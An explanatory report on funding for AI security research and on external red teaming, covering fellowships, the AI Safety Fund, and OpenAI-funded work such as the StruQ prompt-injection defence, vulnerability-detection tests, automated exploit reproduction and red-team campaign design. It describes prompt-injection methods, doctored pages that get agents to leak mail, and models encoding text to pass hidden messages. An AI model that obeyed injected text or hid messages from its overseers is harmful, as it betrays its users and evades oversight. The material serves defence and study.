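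Anthropic openly uses the fellowship, unlike the grants, to recruit. It looked for fellows interested in a full-time role at the company, though it did not guarantee offers. By autumn 2026, over 35% of fellows from past cohorts had joined. Fellows who hope to be hired have a reason to avoid findings that embarrass the company, an incentive that a university grant that doesn't lead to a job would not create. There is no evidence that fellows have held back such findings.

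OpenAI announced a pilot Safety Fellowship in April 2026, to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. *Safety Fellowship*, a listing on an effective altruism website, gave 3 May as the deadline, so applicants had about four weeks. The terms resemble Anthropic's. OpenAI promised a monthly stipend, computing support, mentors and a workspace at Constellation in Berkeley, with the option of working remotely, but did not announce the amounts. Fellows must produce a substantial output by the end, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset.

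OpenAI's fellowship has no security track, but its priority areas include robustness, the oversight of AI agents and high-severity misuse. The prompt-injection project would fit these areas, and a study of AI-assisted hacking might too. A tool for patching web servers would be harder to justify. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* reports that fellows receive API credits but no access to OpenAI's internal systems.

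The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) notes that the announcement came hours after *The New Yorker* reported that OpenAI had dissolved two of its safety teams. OpenAI may have chosen the day with the report in mind, but it is unlikely to have designed the fellowship in response, since the dates, workspace and mentors would have taken more than a few hours to arrange.

Researchers who do not want to depend on one developer can apply to an intermediary. MATS, an educational nonprofit, ran a ten-week fellowship in autumn 2026 that covered security as well as alignment, with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere. It paid fellows $5,000 a month, provided $8,000 a month for computing, and covered housing, meals and travel. Anthropic's stipend is equivalent to about $16,700 a month, so a fellow who chooses independence from a single company can earn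 much less.

### The AI Safety Fund

Developers can also pool money and let someone else choose the projects. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models. In October 2023 they and four philanthropic donors committed more than $10 million to a new AI Safety Fund. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* names the donors as Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, would administer the fund with help from an advisory committee.

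The AI Safety Fund awarded its first round of grants, in 2024, to researchers it had approached. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* restricts support to projects on deployed models, which excludes models still in testing.

Open calls followed late that year. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) invited cybersecurity proposals of up to a year, with planned awards of $350,000 to $600,000 per project. University laboratories, nonprofits, independent researchers and companies with a social mission could apply. Much of the call concerned attacks, including tests of how well models find and exploit flaws, and "uplift studies", which compare people who have an AI model's help with people who do not. Such studies can show defenders which attacks will become easier, but they do not produce patches. The prompt-injection laboratory would have fitted better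 under a separate call, the Fund's *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024), which had a ceiling of $500,000.

The Fund told cybersecurity applicants far more about selection than OpenAI tells applicants for its security grants. It published eight criteria, a conflict-of-interest policy and a template grant agreement, and set a date for answering questions. Reviewers would look at a team's track record, but the Fund was open to newcomers with a promising, well-defined project and suggested that they name experienced advisers. It preferred results to be released under an open licence but allowed applicants to argue for limited access where publication could cause harm. The laboratory's plan to hold back attacks that still work would have met that condition.

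In December 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients, who shared more than $5 million. The average was therefore at least $455,000. They came from over 100 proposals, a success rate of just under 11% at most, compared with less than 2.8% of applications in OpenAI's grant programme by March 2025. Three of the project titles are plainly about cybersecurity:

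- Morgan State University is comparing how people perform in security operations with and without AI tools.
- The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is assessing the risks from AI agents that can operate a computer.
- Nemesys Insights is building a benchmark and running an uplift study for "ICS", which in this field usually means industrial control systems, the equipment that runs factories and power plants.

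Cybersecurity proposals were due on 20 January 2025, almost 11 months before the announcement. Recipients may have learned the result and received money earlier. But Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over the Fund partway through the process. A doctoral student with one year of funding left would have risked running out of money while waiting for the outcome.

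The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* now offers little to new applicants. It lists only two rounds of grants and reserves the remaining money for narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks. The Forum has not disclosed how much is left. The fund began with a little more than $10 million, and the second round alone used over $5 million, so there will probably be few further awards unless donors add more.

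### Whether pooling makes a funder independent

Pooling weakens any one developer's influence over the researchers it funds. If a laboratory finds an embarrassing flaw in Claude, Anthropic could cancel its own credits more easily than it could end a pooled grant on its own. A cash grant also lets the laboratory compare several companies' models, whereas credits from one company push it towards that company's products. In its calls for proposals, the Fund promised that views critical of its donors would not rule out a proposal.

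The promise is less reassuring where the donors share an interest. For example, all four developers might dislike a study that concluded companies should not give AI agents access to email at all. The advisory committee included experts from AI companies alongside independent ones from the beginning. How much each company gave is also unknown, and if one gave most of the money, the fund would be less balanced than its list of donors suggests.

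The change of administrator in 2025 made the Fund less independent. Meridian was an outside body, while the Forum belongs to the industry whose products the grants examine. In the transfer notice, reproduced on a mirror of its website, the AI Safety Fund presents the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and its ability to match research with emerging priorities as advantages. Those connections could help a researcher reach the right engineer quickly, but they also make it easier for developers to influence which topics seem urgent. Nobody has shown that the Forum has rejected a critical project, and it made its December 2025 awards from calls that Meridian had written.

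Donors can have less influence over which projects are funded when a government body distributes the money. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*, describes the Alignment Project, a fund through which the UK AI Security Institute distributes money from governments and companies. OpenAI committed about £5.6 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contributed support. If all of OpenAI's money went into the first round of £27 million, OpenAI supplied about a fifth of that round. The institute has its own priorities and works with the same companies, but it does not sell a model. The Alignment Project is therefore better protected from its corporate donors' influence than the AI Safety Fund is under the Forum. However, it funds alignment research, so a project to patch software would probably not qualify.

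### Why $50,000 in credits does not pay a doctoral student

Suppose the laboratory needs a doctoral student for a year to write the doctored pages, run the experiment and analyse the results, and that the student costs the university $50,000, including stipend, insurance and fees. Real costs vary widely, but this order of magnitude is reasonable, since Granted AI lists Nvidia graduate fellowships at up to $60,000 per award. The 20,000 runs cost another $10,000, bringing the total to $60,000.

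| | With $50,000 in cash | With $50,000 in credits |
|---|---|---|
| Student's year, $50,000 | Paid | Not paid |
| 20,000 runs, $10,000 | Not paid | Paid |
| Support left over | None | $40,000 in credits |
| Cash still needed | $10,000 | $50,000 |

With the cash, the laboratory could apply for $1,000 in credits, make one pass through its pages and still have a useful result. The larger credit award would pay for 100,000 runs, but the laboratory would have nobody to design them. If it found the student's $50,000 elsewhere, the award would save it only the $10,000 it would otherwise have spent on the same developer's models. It could not spend the remaining $40,000 in credits on rent or health insurance, so each dollar of credit would be worth 20 cents to it. Without funding for the student, the project would not happen and the credits would be worth nothing.

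One objection is that an AI agent could now do part of the student's work. The laboratory could spend some of its spare credits on a model that drafts the pages and writes the testing software, which would make the credits worth more than $10,000. A person would still have to choose the question, check the output and take responsibility for the conclusions. Using a developer's model to write tests for the same developer's agent is also risky, because the model may overlook the attacks that the agent handles worst. And if the money is partly meant to train a new security researcher, a model cannot replace the student.

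Credits are close to cash for a team that already pays its staff and has a large bill for model use. If a security group plans to scan 10,000 code repositories at $5 each with one developer's model, $50,000 in that developer's credits covers the bill and frees the same amount of the group's own money. University overheads also reduce how much of a cash grant reaches the student. A university that adds 25% to direct costs for overheads would leave $40,000 of a $50,000 grant, enough to pay for less than ten months of the student's time.

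The programmes differ most in whether they pay for people. The amounts below are for one award or one fellow.

| Programme | Cash | Credits or computing | Staff time | Duration | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | None | $1,000 in credits, rarely more | None promised | No period stated | None stated |
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | None | Up to $1,000 in credits | None promised | Credits expire after 12 months | None stated, but a publication policy applies |
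| Anthropic Fellows Program, security track | $3,850 a week | About $15,000 a month | Mentoring by Anthropic researchers | 4 months, possibly longer | A public output, such as a paper, is the aim |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Monthly stipend, amount not announced | API credits, amount not announced | Mentoring by OpenAI staff | Nearly 5 months | A paper, benchmark, dataset or similar |
| AI Safety Fund, 2024 cybersecurity call | $350,000 to $600,000 planned | None separate from the grant | None promised | Up to 1 year | The proposed research, preferably under an open licence |

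## What the grants paid for and what came of it

In June 2024 OpenAI named eight projects that its security grants had supported. Researchers from five of them have published papers on the subjects OpenAI described, though two of the papers do not credit the company. The results include a training method that stops most simple prompt injections and a test in which language models from 2023 often mistook repaired code for vulnerable code.

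### Five kinds of defensive work

Most of the work that OpenAI has asked for or funded falls into five kinds.

- *Finding and patching flaws in code.* A model can read a program, point to a line where an overlong input would overwrite memory, and draft a correction. It can also rank outstanding patches, so that a small team installs the urgent ones first.
- *Detecting and answering intrusions.* A model can sort alerts, write rules that recognise a piece of malware and summarise what an intruder did. A more ambitious system would also choose the response, such as cutting an infected computer off from the network.
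- *Protecting models and private training data.* An attacker who can query a model may be able to reconstruct some of the private records in its training data. Researchers can redesign the model so that it retains less about each record. They can also run it inside protected hardware, where even the operator's administrators cannot read what users send.
- *Making AI agents resist prompt injection.* Developers can train a model to treat text from a web page or email as material to read and never as an order. They can also monitor what an agent does and stop it if it starts to follow a stranger's instructions.
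- *Training defenders.* A model can explain an unfamiliar log file to a beginner, and a course can teach investigators how to use such a model well. OpenAI also gave many security professionals free ChatGPT accounts, and in 2024 it began extending the offer to whole organisations, starting with Uganda's research and education network.

### What the eight projects left

Three of the five papers credit OpenAI. Only *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) names the grant programme, and it says the researchers' group at UC Santa Cruz used API credits and funding from it. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), from David Wagner's laboratory at Berkeley, lists OpenAI among nine funders without mentioning a particular grant. *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Sparse Coding Architectures* (2024), from Adam Breuer's laboratory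 at Dartmouth, thanks OpenAI for "generous support", along with Dartmouth College, Los Alamos National Laboratory and the US Department of Energy.

The other two papers match OpenAI's descriptions but name different funders. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023) credits a Red Hat research partnership and the US National Science Foundation for work at Boston University. *LLMs Killed the Script Kiddie* (Moskal, Laney and colleagues, 2023) credits a government contract for work at MIT. Both papers appeared within about six months of the programme's opening. The groups may have used this work to win their grants, which would then have paid for later work.

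| Recipient | Subject | Published output | Evidence that the grant contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner laboratory, Berkeley | Prompt injection | Paper and code | Chen and colleagues list OpenAI as one of nine funders |
| Breuer laboratory, Dartmouth | Private training data | Paper | The researchers thank OpenAI and others |
| UC Santa Cruz | Answering intrusions | Paper and code | Castro and colleagues name the programme |
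| Boston University | Flaws in code | Paper and a public test framework | None in the paper |
| MIT | Automated red-teaming | Paper | None on the paper's funding note |
| Mithril Security | Protecting users' data | Code and a white paper | OpenAI presents both as the project's work |
| Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro | Training defenders | Workshop and starter kit | OpenAI presents both as the grantee's work |
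| Coguard | Faulty software settings | OpenAI names none | Not applicable |

Five projects have a related paper, two have a tool or training material, and OpenAI mentions no output for one. Coguard is a company, and its work may have gone into its own product. If so, that would fit less well with OpenAI's request that all projects aim for "maximal public benefit and sharing".

The eight are also a selection from the 28 projects that OpenAI had funded by March 2025. In its announcement that month, OpenAI did not name the others and said only that the programme had taught it about prompt injection, secure code generation and autonomous defence. It probably chose the eight because they had results to report, so the share of projects with a published output may be lower across the whole programme.

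### Teaching a model which text to obey

Prompt injection works because an application usually sends its own instructions and a stranger's text to the model as a single block of text. Chen and colleagues compare this to early payphones, which carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a caller could get free calls by playing the right tone into the handset. Telephone companies fixed the problem by moving the signals to a separate channel. Database programmers similarly began sending commands separately from user input.

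StruQ applies this idea to language models. An application passes the trusted instruction and the untrusted data separately to a front end, a piece of ordinary software that joins them with special markers showing where each part begins. The front end also deletes any copies of the markers from the untrusted data, so that an attacker can't fake the start of a new instruction. It repeats the deletion until no copies remain, because removing one copy can bring together the two halves of another.

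The markers work only if the model follows them, so Chen and colleagues also changed how the model learns to follow instructions. They started with models trained only to continue text and used a standard collection of instructions with correct answers. They left half of the examples unchanged. Where the remaining examples came with data, they hid a second instruction in it. About half of the time they just added the instruction, and otherwise they put it after a fake answer that made the original task look finished. The correct response always answered the trusted instruction and ignored the hidden one.

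The hidden instructions came from the same collection as the trusted ones, so the model could not tell them apart by wording and had to learn which to follow from their position. A model trained only on suspicious-looking injections may learn to ignore suspicious wording instead.

The researchers tested two small open-weight models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, on 208 tasks. An attack succeeded if it made the model print a chosen word instead of just doing its task.

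| Attack | Llama, undefended | Llama with StruQ | Mistral, undefended | Mistral with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most successful hand-written attack | 96% | 1% | 96% | 2% |
| Attack that another AI model improves over about 100 attempts | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Attack optimised with access to the model's internals | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

StruQ had little effect on the quality of the models' ordinary answers. On a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, Llama won 67.2% of comparisons without StruQ and 67.6% with it, while Mistral fell from 80.0% to 78.7%. Defences that only changed the prompt were much less effective at stopping attacks. One hand-written attack succeeded against the undefended Llama 96% of the time. A warning in the prompt reduced that rate to 83%, and repeating the original task after the data reduced it to 39%, compared with zero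 for StruQ.

The two optimised attacks are the main reason for caution. Both need more than 100 times as much computing as the others, and the one in the last row also needs access that developers of closed models don't give to outsiders. The other doesn't need that access, and it still worked on more than a third of the tasks with Mistral. Even a 1% success rate matters if an attacker can try repeatedly, since 300 independent attempts would produce three successes on average. Chen and colleagues say that StruQ is not fully secure.

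Their results also do not transfer directly to the AI agents of 2026. In the test, the model gave a single reply to a short text, whereas an agent may read dozens of pages and then send an email or make a payment. The prompt-injection laboratory could not add StruQ to a commercial email agent, because the method requires retraining the model. The laboratory would have to build an agent on an open-weight model, and API credits do not pay for that.

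The idea of separating instructions by trust reached commercial products. OpenAI's "instruction hierarchy", published several months after StruQ, gives different priority to the developer's instructions, the user's requests and text from outside tools. Chen and colleagues report that OpenAI used it in GPT-4o mini. They regard it as a generalisation of their approach, but that does not mean OpenAI took the idea from them. The hierarchy did not solve prompt injection, which OpenAI's safety bounty still covered in 2026.

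### Whether a model can recognise vulnerable code

Ullah and colleagues wanted to know whether a programmer could rely on a language model as a security assistant. They built SecLLMHolmes, an automated test with 228 pieces of code, and ran it on eight models available in October 2023, including GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2.

They wrote 48 of the pieces by hand, covering eight common types of flaw at three levels of difficulty, with a patched version of each vulnerable program. Another 30 came from 15 real flaws in four open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, again with the code before and after the repair. All 15 flaws became public in 2023, after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The last 150 were altered versions of the hand-written programs, for example with different variable names or extra spaces.

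The patched twins are the most useful part of the design, because a model that called everything vulnerable would find every flaw and still score only 50%. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4 whether a hand-written program contained a particular flaw, it answered correctly for 27 of 48, barely better than guessing. With a worked example and instructions to reason step by step, its best score was 43 of 48 (about 90%), the highest of any model.

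But even a model that was right 90% of the time about both vulnerable and safe functions would raise many false alarms, because most real code has no flaw. Suppose a company checks 1,000 functions, of which ten are vulnerable. The model would find nine of the ten flaws but also raise 99 false alarms, so 92% of its warnings would be wrong.

Other results suggested that the models relied partly on superficial clues. Changing names and adding certain library functions caused wrong answers in 17% of cases for GPT-4 and 26% for PaLM 2. Some models became more likely to approve an unsafe function when the researchers renamed it "non_vulnerable". In one of the hard examples, a program passed a user's password to the database safely, but in a different function from the one that wrote the query. Every model missed this and reported a flaw. On the real code, all the models gave several wrong answers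 and often reported flaws that the maintainers had already fixed.

The researchers also checked whether the models gave the right reasons, by comparing their explanations with those of security experts. They automated the comparison, partly with GPT-4 itself, and found 7 errors when they checked 100 verdicts by hand. The scores for reasoning are therefore less certain than those for yes-or-no answers.

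These percentages are for models that developers have long since replaced. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that its models had found vulnerabilities in open-source software. Members of the Boston group also got much more encouraging results on a related task. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), by Saad Ullah, Gianluca Stringhini and six others, describes CVE-GENIE, a system of AI agents that starts from a public report of a known flaw. The agents set up the vulnerable program, then write an exploit and a program to check that the exploit works.

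The researchers ran the system on 841 flaws from June 2024 to May 2025, using OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. It reproduced 428 (51%) of them, at an average cost of about $2.77 per flaw. At that price, one $10,000 increment from the original grant fund would cover about 3,600 flaws. The system reproduced 73% of the flaws in libraries and frameworks but only 18% of those in desktop applications, partly because the agents could type commands but could not click through a graphical interface.

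CVE-GENIE receives a report that a flaw exists, and often the patch as well, whereas a model in SecLLMHolmes had to decide whether anything was wrong. Its results therefore do not show that models have solved that problem from 2023. In a smaller test on 15 flaws that CVE-GENIE could normally reproduce, it succeeded with only nine when the researchers gave it just the written description. The main advance is in checking, because running an exploit gives much stronger evidence than a model's opinion about code and removes many false alarms before they reach a person. People still review findings, as the manual checks in Patch the Planet show.

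The acknowledgements thank four OpenAI employees for discussions and guidance, which suggests a continuing relationship but is not evidence that the grant paid for the work. Other researchers' work on reproducing flaws, such as *NICE* (2026), cites the paper.

### Language models as network guards

The Santa Cruz paper is the clearest case of a result the programme helped fund, and it was largely unfavourable to language models. Castro and colleagues compared these models with agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. The comparison used a simulated network from an earlier research competition. Five defenders each guarded part of it while simulated employees tried to work and a simulated attacker tried to spread. The defenders lost points whenever employees could not use a service.

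A team of five reinforcement-learning agents averaged −493 against several types of attacker, while a team that used GPT-4o mini averaged −2,547, about five times the penalty. The GPT-4o mini team also took 78 minutes to finish a test that the other team finished in 45 seconds. In a real intrusion, a slow defender may still be choosing its response after the attacker has moved to another machine.

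The comparison favoured the reinforcement-learning team in some ways. Its agents had trained in the same simulator, and the timing excluded that training. The language models had only a written description of their job, and the researchers deliberately did not tell them how the scoring worked. The scoring also penalised outages rather than theft, so a defender that shut down a compromised service could lose more points than one that let an attacker stay. Against one attacker, the language models scored worse than no defenders, and Castro and colleagues argue that the score did not properly reflect the network's security in that case.

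They also had a practical reason to keep language models in the team. The language model gave a reason for each action, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent acts without explanation. The researchers designed a one-byte message that both kinds of agent could use to share warnings in a mixed team. But the language model sometimes misread which agent had sent a warning, so it could give a fluent explanation based on a false premise.

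Each experiment had only two runs of 500 steps, and the researchers chose small models to save time and money. The scores are weak evidence of how the best models of 2026 would perform, although a larger model could make the speed problem worse. Research on the subject has continued with other funders. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026), which cites the Santa Cruz paper, had support from the US Military Academy and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

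### Privacy tools and training

The Dartmouth researchers used sparse coding, which represents each input with a small number of active features, to try to stop attackers from reconstructing private training data. A network built this way retains less unnecessary detail about its training data, so an attacker can recover less. Researchers had studied sparse coding for three decades for other purposes, but the Dartmouth group describes its paper as the first study of such networks as a defence against this attack. The method avoids complicated tuning, but in the worst case its basic version takes as long to run as some of the best existing defences.

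Mithril Security worked on protecting the data that users send to a trained model. It built a proof of concept for running models in secure enclaves, areas of a computer that outsiders cannot inspect. A hospital could then send patient notes to an AI provider without exposing them to the provider's administrators. Enclaves would not help with the Dartmouth problem, because a model's answer can still reveal something about its training data even when the user's question is hidden.

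Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro created a workshop on using AI for investigations that use public information, and a free starter kit for students, journalists and security staff. He focused particularly on people who investigate atrocity crimes and on intelligence students at Johns Hopkins University. OpenAI does not report how many people took part or what they could do afterwards. Coguard planned to use AI to find dangerous software settings, which existing tools look for with fixed rules that quickly become outdated.

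### What the ban on offensive projects meant

In its 2023 call, OpenAI ruled out offensive-security projects "at this time", yet it funded the MIT group's work on automated red-teaming. The group was also testing AI agents in capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find hidden text.

The MIT paper from 2023 describes the same approach in more detail. Moskal and colleagues connected GPT-3.5 to a small, isolated test network. The model planned a step, produced commands to carry it out and reported the result, which it then used to plan the next step. The researchers first guided the model by hand and then automated the whole loop, from exploring the network to copying data out of it. They wanted to help penetration testers find weaknesses before criminals did, but called their results "promising, yet concerning" and asked whether such a system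 could make inexperienced attackers more capable.

OpenAI has not explained how this fits its rule. The rule could ban a purpose, a technique or a form of release.

If OpenAI meant to ban offensive techniques, it should have rejected the MIT project and much of the other work. Chen and colleagues adapted two strong attacks and invented their own variations to test StruQ, and Castro and colleagues programmed simulated intruders. Researchers cannot show that a defence works without attacking it, so such a ban would have left little room for serious testing.

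OpenAI asked for the widest possible sharing, and nothing in the call suggests a ban on *release*, which would let researchers build an attack tool as long as they did not publish it. Moskal and colleagues had published examples of their prompts eight months before OpenAI presented the project as one of its successes. Researchers may still limit release by choice. The Boston group limited CVE-GENIE to flaws with a public patch, and argued that this stops attackers from using the exploits. That is too optimistic, because it protects only organisations that have installed the patches, and many take months to do so.

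A ban on offensive *purpose* fits the awards best. Under this reading, OpenAI would reject a project meant to break into other people's systems, or to supply tools for doing so, but could fund an attack in a test network that helped defenders. This also explains the capture-the-flag work, since one aim of the programme was to measure what models could do, and these exercises are a common way to do that. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) reported solving 95% of a set of high-school-level challenges with simple prompts and a simple agent design, after earlier studies had reported 29%, 40% and 72%. Defenders who relied on the older figures would have underestimated what an attacker could do with the same models.

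The only evidence for this reading is the projects that OpenAI funded and chose to name. OpenAI may have rejected other proposals with equally defensive aims because their methods looked too dangerous, or it may have made an exception for MIT. Applicants can also easily claim a defensive purpose, so a funder who applies such a rule has to look for evidence of that purpose, such as an isolated test network, permission from the target's owner and a plan for handling anything dangerous the project produces.

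The prompt-injection laboratory's proposal would break a ban on attack techniques, because all 500 of its doctored pages are attempted attacks. It would comply with a ban based on the research's purpose, since the laboratory is comparing defences. It would also partly comply with a ban on releasing attacks, because the laboratory plans to temporarily withhold the pages whose attacks work.

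## How external red-team networks select and use experts

Unlike grant holders, who choose their own questions and may work on them for months, members of a red-team network wait for the developer to contact them and may then spend only a few hours on a question it has chosen. OpenAI has published its criteria for selecting experts for its list and a description of how it runs a red-teaming campaign with them.

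### OpenAI's Red Teaming Network

In its 2023 call, OpenAI asked for proven expertise in a relevant field, a commitment to AI safety and no conflicts of interest. It also favoured people from different regions and under-represented groups, and people fluent in more than one language. Applicants did not need technical ability or experience with language models. A chemist who could not program was therefore eligible, which makes sense if the company needs to know whether a model's answers about chemistry are dangerous.

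In the call, OpenAI did not say how much it would pay members. Each member agreed with the company on a time commitment, which could be as little as five to ten hours a year. Such small commitments suit some fields better than others. In five hours, a lawyer could judge 30 legal answers at ten minutes each, while a penetration tester might need that long to set up the software and learn how the model behaves.

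Joining OpenAI's network did not guarantee work, partly because the company wanted new perspectives in later campaigns. However, a tester who has never seen the previous model cannot easily tell whether an old weakness has returned.

The rule on conflicts of interest is hard to apply in security, because people who are good at attacking AI systems often study them or sell protection for them. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that early access to a model can give testers an unfair advantage in research or business. If OpenAI hired the prompt-injection laboratory to test a new email agent, the laboratory could start planning its next paper before its rivals had seen the product. OpenAI did not explain in its call how large an outside interest had to be to exclude someone.

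Applications to OpenAI's red-teaming network closed on 1 December 2023. OpenAI said it might reopen them "in the near future", but in November 2026 its page still described them as closed. At the end of 2024, it separately invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models. In April 2026, it invited people from a "vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" to test GPT-5.5's biological safeguards, and also took new applications (*GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). That list may or may not be part of the 2023 network. An undated OpenAI job advertisement, *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, includes inviting known experts and looking for new outside collaborations among the duties. OpenAI evidently still keeps a pool of testers in biology, but security researchers who missed the 2023 deadline have no equivalent application form.

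### Planning a campaign

Ahmad and colleagues start with what the developer does not yet know about a model. Staff usually set the first priorities because they have seen the early test results, and outside experts then narrow or widen them. Ideally, each area of testing has a starting hypothesis about what could go wrong, who would be harmed, and by whom or what. In cybersecurity, the developer wants to know how people could use the model for attack and defence, and whether it meaningfully changes the speed, cost or skill involved.

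Suppose a developer is about to release a coding agent that can also read its user's email. The product and the figures for its campaign are invented. The developer writes two hypotheses:

- A person with little training can use the agent to turn a published flaw into a working attack within a day.
- A stranger's web page can make the agent forward its user's private mail.

The developer needs different testers for each hypothesis because the user would be the attacker if the agent exploited a published flaw, but the victim if it obeyed a doctored page. To test the published flaw, it picks four penetration testers and two programmers with no security training. It includes the programmers because this hypothesis is about beginners, and a network of experts has few of them. To test the doctored pages, it picks the laboratory's two researchers and four people who can write attacks in languages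 other than English.

If all 12 people work ten hours each, the campaign has 120 hours of testing, or three working weeks for one person. A determined attacker could easily spend longer, so if the testers find no flaw, the developer should not treat that as proof that there is none.

The right mix of experts depends on the product. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it was more concerned about misleading images and bias.

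### Choosing which version to test

The developer must also decide how finished the model should be when outsiders see it. Ahmad and colleagues describe four levels of access, though they don't consider the list complete.

| Version | What testers can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased, without safeguards | Early signs of what the model can do, in time to influence later training | It is hard to use, may not show the model's full abilities, and may need special preparation |
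| Unreleased, with some safeguards | Whether the model refuses dangerous requests, and what further training has enabled it to do | It is less safe than the planned product |
| Unreleased, with safeguards in the model and around it | Whether outer protections such as filters also work | It may lack the live service's monitoring and enforcement |
| Released product | How the whole service performs, including its monitoring and connected tools | Users already have access to any flaws |

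In the invented campaign, the laboratory tries the same 100 doctored pages on three versions of the agent. When the model's own training is the only protection, 40 pages cause a leak. After the developer adds a filter, 10 do. On the released product, which also has monitoring, 8 do. Testers who saw only the released product would report 8 leaks without knowing that the filter was stopping another 30 attacks that work on the model alone. If an update broke the filter, the leak rate could rise to almost 40%.

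A version without any safeguards would be less useful for this test. It might fail to forward the mail because it could not operate the email program, which would not show that it could resist an attack. Testing the hypothesis about published flaws on an early version could give the developer advance warning, but the developer would have to repeat the test after further training made the model more capable.

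OpenAI's 2024 paper also acknowledges that some work needs deeper access than any of these levels provides. Examples are interpretability research, which studies the calculations inside a model, and thorough attempts to bring out everything a model can do.

### Running the tests and using the results

Testers need instructions that describe the model, its known limits, its safeguards and the risks that matter most. When OpenAI wants to discover new risks, it often leaves testers free to explore. In a more structured campaign, it can give them specific threats to test and a set format for their findings. A detailed description of the safeguards saves testers time, but a real attacker would not have it, so the developer may want some testers to work without one.

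Ahmad and colleagues list three ways to give testers access. An API lets the laboratory run hundreds of pages automatically. Through the ordinary product, testers see how the agent behaves for a customer. A special testing platform can show several of the model's answers side by side, which makes inconsistencies easier to spot. The penetration testers in the invented campaign also need a practice network to attack, and the developer must make sure the agent cannot reach anything outside it.

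OpenAI usually asks testers to record their findings in a set format. A record might contain the prompt, the model's output, the type of risk, and a severity rating with the reason for it. For example, a researcher who successfully used a web page to attack an agent could attach the page and a log of the agent's actions, classify the result as a leak of private data, and rate its severity as high. A note that the attack worked in seven of ten attempts, without any action by the user, would help staff check the rating.

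Staff then compare the findings with the developer's rules. Some findings are easy to classify, such as an agent sending its user's passwords to a stranger. The existing rules may not cover others, such as a web page getting the agent to enter the user's job title in a form. In those cases, the developer has to write a new rule or change the behaviour it wants from the model.

The last step is to turn the findings into tests that the developer can easily repeat. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI used testers' prompts as starting examples and had GPT-4 write more. It then used GPT-4 to check whether the language model that prepares requests for the image generator had refused forbidden prompts or rewritten them sufficiently. Testers also found that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which led OpenAI to study whether one model could encrypt text for another to decrypt.

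The developer of the email agent could do the same with 30 successful attacks. If a model wrote 20 variations of each, the developer would have 600 test cases to run before every update. The tests should also include ordinary pages, because an agent that refused to read anything would otherwise get a perfect score. Even then, the variations would resemble the original 30 attacks, so the agent could pass all of them and still fall for a different kind of attack.

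### Limits and criticism

OpenAI acknowledges several limits of external red teaming. Results can go out of date because developers change models after release, and campaigns take so much time and money that smaller organisations may not be able to run them at scale. Testers can also suffer psychological harm from reading disturbing material and thinking like attackers. Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental-health support, fair pay and informed consent.

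They expect red teaming to need more skill as models improve, since fewer people will be able to judge a model's most advanced answers. This is less of a problem in cybersecurity, where testers can often run an exploit to see whether it works, as the Boston University researchers did with CVE-GENIE. But testers can't quickly check whether a model's plan for a long intrusion would succeed against a real company's defenders.

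Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that developers mostly look for flaws in individual models and neglect the systems and organisations around them. Red-teaming in the military and in cybersecurity also challenges the assumptions behind a plan. Testing an AI product after the company has built it is too late to challenge many of those assumptions. The paper proposes red-teaming at seven stages, from the first idea for a system to its retirement, with a separate level of testing for the model itself.

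Before the developer built the email agent, for example, a red team could have asked why it needed to read strangers' web pages and send mail without its user's approval. If the developer had required approval for every message, many doctored pages would have been harmless even when they fooled the model. The 12 testers in the invented campaign arrive after the developer has decided not to require approval, so they can only measure the effects of that decision.

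Majumdar and colleagues also warn that red-teaming is only a performance if the organisation does not track the problems, fix them and check the fixes. OpenAI had already accepted parts of this criticism in 2024, when Ahmad and colleagues wrote that red-teaming needs outside standards for acceptable risk and clear responsibility for the risks that testers find. They also distinguished between a model and the system around it, and the last two of their access levels include system safeguards. But OpenAI's staff still choose the first priorities, and the testers start work once there is a model to test.

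### From individual experts to specialist organisations

Individual experts are useful when a developer needs a judgement about medicine or a demonstration of a new attack, but they are less able to maintain large test sets or follow a model through months of training. Developers have increasingly used specialist organisations for this work. By the end of 2024, OpenAI listed outside testing organisations and the American and British AI safety institutes as part of its process, alongside its network of individuals.

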